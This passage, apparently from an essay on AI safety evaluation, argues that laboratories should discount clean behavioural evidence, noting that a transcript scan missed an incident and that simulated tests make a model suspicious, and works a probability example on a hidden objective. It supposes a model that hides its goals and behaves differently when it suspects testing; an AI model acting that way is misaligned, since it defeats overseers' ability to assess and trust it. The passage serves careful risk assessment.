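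The same standard should apply to behavioural evidence. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed an incident, and its simulated tests often make the model suspicious, so laboratories should also discount a good record in those tests. They can still use both kinds of evidence after discounting them. In the example, a clean result from a doubtful method lowered the chance of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent. Ignoring that result would discard real information, but recording the chance as 1.2 per cent would be a worse mistake, because it would understate the risk about fivefold.
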